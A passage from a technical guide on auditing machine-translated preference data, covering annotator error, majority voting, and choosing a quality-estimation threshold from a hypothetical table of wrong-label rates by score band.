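With $o = 10\%$ and $e = 5\%$, the true rate is only about 5.6%. With $e = 10\%$, the annotators' mistakes alone would explain the result. A majority vote of three annotators helps. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But annotators will tend to make the same mistakes on difficult pairs.

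Bilingual annotators can also label the English originals. Like the English control for LLM judges (section 6), this helps separate translation damage from ordinary disagreement. Different people should judge the two versions, or the same people after a long break, so that remembering the English doesn't influence how they judge the translation.

### Using the audit to set a QE threshold

An audit can also show whether QE scores identify wrong labels in a particular language. For a hypothetical collection of 10,000 pairs, the developer ranks the pairs by QE score, for example by the lowest score among each pair's three texts. They then divide the ranking into five equal bands and have native speakers check 40 pairs from each.

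| QE score band | Wrong labels among 40 | Estimated wrong labels in the band | Wrong labels left after dropping this band and all lower ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 500 of 2,000 | 6.3% |
| Second | 4 | 200 of 2,000 | 5.0% |
| Middle | 3 | 150 of 2,000 | 3.8% |
| Fourth | 2 | 100 of 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Highest | 1 | 50 of 2,000 | no pairs left |

Dropping the lowest band would remove half of the wrong labels, along with three sound pairs for each corrupted one. Dropping the second band as well would remove nine sound pairs for each additional corrupted one. A sensible threshold is therefore the score that separates these two bands. If data are too scarce to drop even the lowest band, the developer could keep it and use the estimated error rates in the corrected DPO loss from section 7.

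Forty pairs per band are only enough for a first estimate. The 95% interval is about 14% to 40% for the lowest band and 4% to 23% for the second, so the difference between them could be partly chance. The developer should have native speakers check about 100 more pairs on each side of the proposed threshold, rather than more pairs in every band.

The threshold applies only to this language, translator, QE model and kind of text. Abdullahi and colleagues used one threshold for every language (section 6). Checking even 100 pairs in each language their native speakers didn't cover would have shown whether the threshold was badly wrong for that language.

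The native speakers might also find about the same number of wrong labels in every band. QE would then be no better than random selection at finding corrupted pairs in that language, whatever the threshold. The developer could still use the 200 checked pairs to test an LLM judge. If the judge's choices matched those of the native speakers much more often than the English labels did, it could check the rest of the collection. Otherwise, the remaining options would be to relabel the data or collect new pairs in the language itself.
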